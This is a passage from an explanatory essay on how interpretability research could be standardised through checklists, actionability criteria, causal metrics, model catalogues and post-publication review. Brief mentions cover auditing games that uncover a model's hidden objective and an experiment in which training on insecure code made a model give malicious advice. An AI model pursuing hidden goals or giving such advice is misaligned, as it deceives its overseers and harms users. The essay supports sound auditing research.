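Progress on one challenge depends on the others. Suppose a bank wants to tell refused applicants how to get approved next time. It might define an explanation as the smallest feasible change that reverses the decision. Feasibility is a property the bank has to specify, for example by ruling out changes to an applicant's age. To evaluate the advice, the bank checks whether applicants who follow it get their loans. If many are refused again because the bank has since updated its model, the definition needs to cover future models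 too. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that researchers may start with any of the four challenges.

Moshkovitz and colleagues particularly criticize how researchers evaluate explanations. Some researchers prove that a method has a certain property, some calculate automatic scores and some run studies with people, but they rarely connect the results. Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat each automatic score as a hypothesis about a particular task. For example, researchers could test whether loan officers catch more errors when explanations are more stable. If so, a stability score could serve as a cheaper test for that task. This would give people a reason to choose one of the hundreds of existing metrics, though someone would have to run the human study first.

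Applications also require someone with the power to act. A developer can change the training data, while a doctor may only be able to limit what the system does. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that most methods reveal something about a model without specifying what anyone may change in response.

They address methods that claim to help a particular group of people, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption is reasonable, since explaining how a small network combines permutations doesn't have to help a loan officer. But their main survey percentages don't separate the exempt papers from the rest, which leaves some of the argument unclear. Scientific claims about a model also need clear definitions and a test that they could fail.

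### The checklist applied to two methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five things a paper should have: a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation in the intended setting with people involved. They don't expect any one paper to satisfy every point. Their example of a good definition comes from counterfactual explanations, and their example of a bad one is extracting "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept.

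A counterfactual method for Alice's mortgage can have a precise objective:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve and x′ being feasible

Here x is her application, x′ is the changed application, d measures the size of the change, and f is the model's decision. An example for the concept-based method is an SAE feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

| Check | Counterfactual explanation | Labelled SAE feature |
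|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Yes, once the bank specifies d and which changes are feasible | Only partly. The training objective is precise, but it doesn't define a concept |
| Falsifiable claim | Yes. Change the application and run the model | Yes, if someone specifies which texts should activate the feature |
| Faithfulness | The same run shows whether the decision changes | Testable by changing the feature, but many features detect a concept without affecting the output |
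| Concrete application | Advice for refused applicants | Exploring what a model represents |
| Tested in its intended setting | Requires following applicants who take the advice | The auditing game with a hidden objective comes close |

The counterfactual method does better mostly because its claim is more modest. It describes a change in the input and the resulting change in the decision, which anyone with access to the model can check. A claim about concepts inside a network is harder to define and test, but it might reveal a problem that no counterfactual would. If reviewers applied the checklist too strictly, researchers might prefer questions that are easy to define over more important ones.

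Advice can pass the first three checks perfectly and still not be useful. Alice may be unable to earn another $10,000, or the bank may have changed its model by the time she does. The last two checks test for these problems, and they also require the most resources.

### What an explanation allows people to do

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research partly by its effects outside interpretability. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some other goal, such as better performance or safety. They define an action as a decision that a person would not otherwise have made.

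One proposal is to rate actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. A statement like "This could inform safety research" rates low on both. One of the proposal's better examples is a robotics study that used influence functions to find harmful training demonstrations. After removing them, the researchers matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data.

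Their six-point checklist, which overlaps with that of Moshkovitz and colleagues, calls for researchers to define a goal, identify an audience, propose an action, test it, use realistic settings and measure success by what the work makes possible. The audience affects the form of the result. A developer may need scores for individual training examples, while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.

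The main addition is a comparison with methods from outside the field. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They argue that a new steering method should also be tested against prompting and fine-tuning. AxBench did this and found that prompting worked far better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which a comparison among SAEs would not have shown.

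The definition can be hard to apply because it may be unclear what people would have done without the explanation. A developer who removes bad training data after seeing influence scores might have found the same data by searching the dataset. Comparing teams with and without the scores would help determine whether the scores made a difference.

Research can also take years to become actionable. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns to stored information. They proposed no specific action, but researchers later built on their work to edit facts in models. Orgad and colleagues accept that such work is valuable, and want people to track actionability without requiring it of every paper.

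Researchers who try to produce actionable work don't always succeed. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

### Five kinds of test for model internals

Barez and colleagues propose common tests for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers often use measures that can't be compared. Their framework has five dimensions:

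| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of changing the parts? | Compare each score with the effect of an intervention |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Count the inputs on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random seeds or reworded inputs |
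| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove them, then keep only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask people to predict the model's behaviour with and without it |

They give a formula for each test. For a set of parts S, two of the causal measures are:

- Necessity = 1 − (performance without S ÷ original performance)
- Sufficiency = performance with only S active ÷ original performance

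Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of four-option questions right. Removing five attention heads lowers its accuracy to 30%, and keeping only those heads active gives 45%. The heads' necessity is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67, and their sufficiency is 45/90, or 0.5.

These scores are not adjusted for guessing, which gets 25% of the questions right. Heads that preserved none of the model's ability would therefore still have a sufficiency of 0.28, and removing all of its ability would give a necessity of only 0.72. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random parts of the same size, which would help reveal this problem. They also acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones.

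Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of other behaviours. If removing the heads lowers the score by 60 points on history questions, 10 on arithmetic and 5 on grammar, specificity is 60/75, or 0.8. Adding a task on which the score falls by 15 points lowers specificity to 0.67, although the heads are the same. Two laboratories would therefore need the same comparison tasks as well as the same formula to compare their results.

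Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including failures, and to compare their method with simple alternatives. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this proposal. MIB tests methods for finding circuits and causal variables, RAVEL tests whether methods can locate a given concept, and SAEBench combines several tests of sparse autoencoders. None replaces the human studies in the fifth dimension, which are slow and expensive. The full set of tests may also cost too much for large studies.

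The framework covers only mechanistic interpretability, so a bank couldn't use it unchanged to compare an SAE feature with a counterfactual explanation. But some of its questions would still apply. For instance, the bank could retrain the model and check whether a counterfactual stays the same.

### Catalogues of models and findings

Better tests would not help much if later researchers couldn't find the results. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) propose a discipline that studies trained models much as other sciences study physical or biological systems. They argue that interest in a model now drops once a better one appears, even if millions of people still use it.

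Biecek and colleagues think detailed studies of single models can produce lasting knowledge. They consider the discovery of induction heads in small, early language models still relevant to much larger models, whereas the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 are obsolete. They compare this to neuroscience, where the study of one patient, H.M., revealed the role of the hippocampus in memory. Such cases suggest hypotheses, which researchers then need to test on other models or patients to find out how general they are.

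The proposal has three connected parts. A catalogue of datasets would track the material used to test models, since one serious analysis can involve dozens of datasets and thousands of cases. A catalogue of models would record which model came from which. A repository would store findings about particular model versions.

Each entry in the repository would describe one finding, such as a shortcut, circuit, bias or failure, and include the material needed to reproduce it. For example, an entry might record the lopsided effect that Tripathy and Buckmann found in Gemma 3's mortgage decisions and link to the opposite result in Qwen2.5. Someone using a fine-tuned version of either model would then know what to check.

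Biecek and colleagues suggest that known biases and circuits could carry over from a model's entry to the entries of its descendants. These inherited findings would be useful warnings, but each would have to be tested again before anyone relied on it, because further training can change a model in unexpected ways. They cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

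Much of the infrastructure already exists in separate places:

| Part of the proposal | Existing examples | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | OpenML, Datasheets for Datasets | Standard descriptions of datasets |
| Evaluations | HELM | Shared scenarios, measures and results |
| Models | Hugging Face, Model Cards | More than a million models, and a standard way to document them |
| Links between them | Ecosystem Graphs | Maps of how models connect to datasets and applications |
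| Findings | Neuronpedia | A searchable collection of SAE features |

The largest gap is the lack of a single place to record findings of every kind. Biecek and colleagues propose a catalogue, citing as a precedent MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of computer attackers' techniques that security professionals have widely adopted. A non-profit consortium would own the new catalogue, check entries and delay publication of dangerous vulnerabilities when necessary. It would need steady funding because such a catalogue quickly goes out of date.

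The repository would require a shared vocabulary for model parts and behaviours, so it would have some of the same problem as the handbook. But agreeing on that vocabulary is a smaller task than defining "explanation", because contributors could agree on how to record a model version, an intervention and its effect even if they disagreed about whether the result explained anything.

### Review after publication

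Lan and colleagues propose organising records around claims instead of models. They point out that replications, failed experiments and small corrections often appear only in forum comments, chat servers or social media threads, where later researchers may never find them. Their platform would collect this material and let people review a claim at any time after publication.

Each claim would link to the claims, experiments and individual plots it depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark any claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following that claim. In the dispute over permutations, for example, the modulo 53 results would have led the platform to flag the claim that the earlier interventions specifically supported the coset account.

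This could speed up correction, but only if people had recorded the right dependencies. Lan and colleagues don't expect any graph to be complete, and allow researchers to keep different versions. They also suggest that language models could help trace dependencies and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Because these estimates might look more exact than they are, Lan and colleagues leave the final judgement to people.

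The platform would also host guidelines that researchers could debate and revise. Lan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary study that uses activation patching on a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study aims to identify which parts of the model are responsible for the flags. Auditors reproduce the main results but notice that the study measures only the probability of the answer "urgent".

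That could mislead. Suppose restoring one part raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "not urgent" from 20% to 30% each, while all other answers become less likely. The part seems important by the study's measure, although it hasn't changed the model's preference between the two diagnoses. The auditors therefore compare the model's scores for the two answers directly. They find that several parts that had looked important have little effect, or the opposite effect, and the study's main claim fails.

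Other projects already do some of what the platform would do. OpenReview hosts public reviews of papers, LessWrong hosts long technical discussions, and ARBOR lets researchers share unfinished work on reasoning models. Second Look Research publishes replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform has no users yet, and Barez and colleagues, who include Lan, call the proposal largely conceptual.

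Attracting users may be the hardest part, because careers depend more on publishing new papers than on checking old ones. Lan and colleagues hope public portfolios of reviews and replications would earn people credit. The other proposals also depend on changing what the field rewards. Biecek and colleagues want conferences to accept studies of existing models as a separate category, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to count a well-formulated problem as a contribution.

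### Whether the field should standardise now

Some researchers think it is too early for common definitions, tests and records. If many current methods are misleading, building general theories around them could preserve their mistakes, and it might be better to discard the methods and try something new. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can be goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, and need not be theorems about existing methods.

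Lan and colleagues answer a similar objection by proposing minimal, revisable guidelines. They expect general techniques such as activation patching and steering to last even if particular tools don't. The history of SAEs supports some caution about detailed standards. One written when SAEs were most popular might have become outdated as soon as researchers compared SAEs with linear probes. A rule to compare every method with a simple alternative would still be useful.

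Another objection is that quick experiments help people sooner than foundational work, which may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that a sound theory could prevent wasted effort and lead to larger advances. That may be true, but they offer little evidence for it, and most people in their survey said existing methods had helped them. Some of the most useful corrections in the field also came from fairly quick experiments. AxBench, for example, didn't need an agreed definition of a concept to show that prompting steers models better than SAEs.

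AxBench is also relevant to whether theory can follow practice in XAI, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that XAI has no comparable measure of progress. That seems right for the field as a whole, but for some tasks researchers can measure progress, such as how well a method steers a model or finds a hidden objective. Theory might develop from those results first.

The argument against standardizing explanations is strongest where people need different things. A refused loan applicant, a loan officer and a bank executive have different questions, and a single standard explanation would serve at least two of them badly. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, makes a related argument for curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody knows in advance which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, so they treat actionability as one measure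 of success and not a condition for doing the research.

Biecek and colleagues argue that researchers can share standards and meetings without giving up their own methods. The Society for Neuroscience, for example, brought together people who study the brain's anatomy, physiology and psychology without merging those fields. The argument responds to the possible objection that fragmentation is just healthy specialisation, and that forcing groups together would dilute their expertise.

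Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want a universal benchmark either, because tasks and users differ. Most of these proposals therefore allow several kinds of explanation, as long as researchers specify each one's purpose. A shared repository could hold both sets of Shapley scores for the copied-feature example if it recorded how each calculation treated the absent features.
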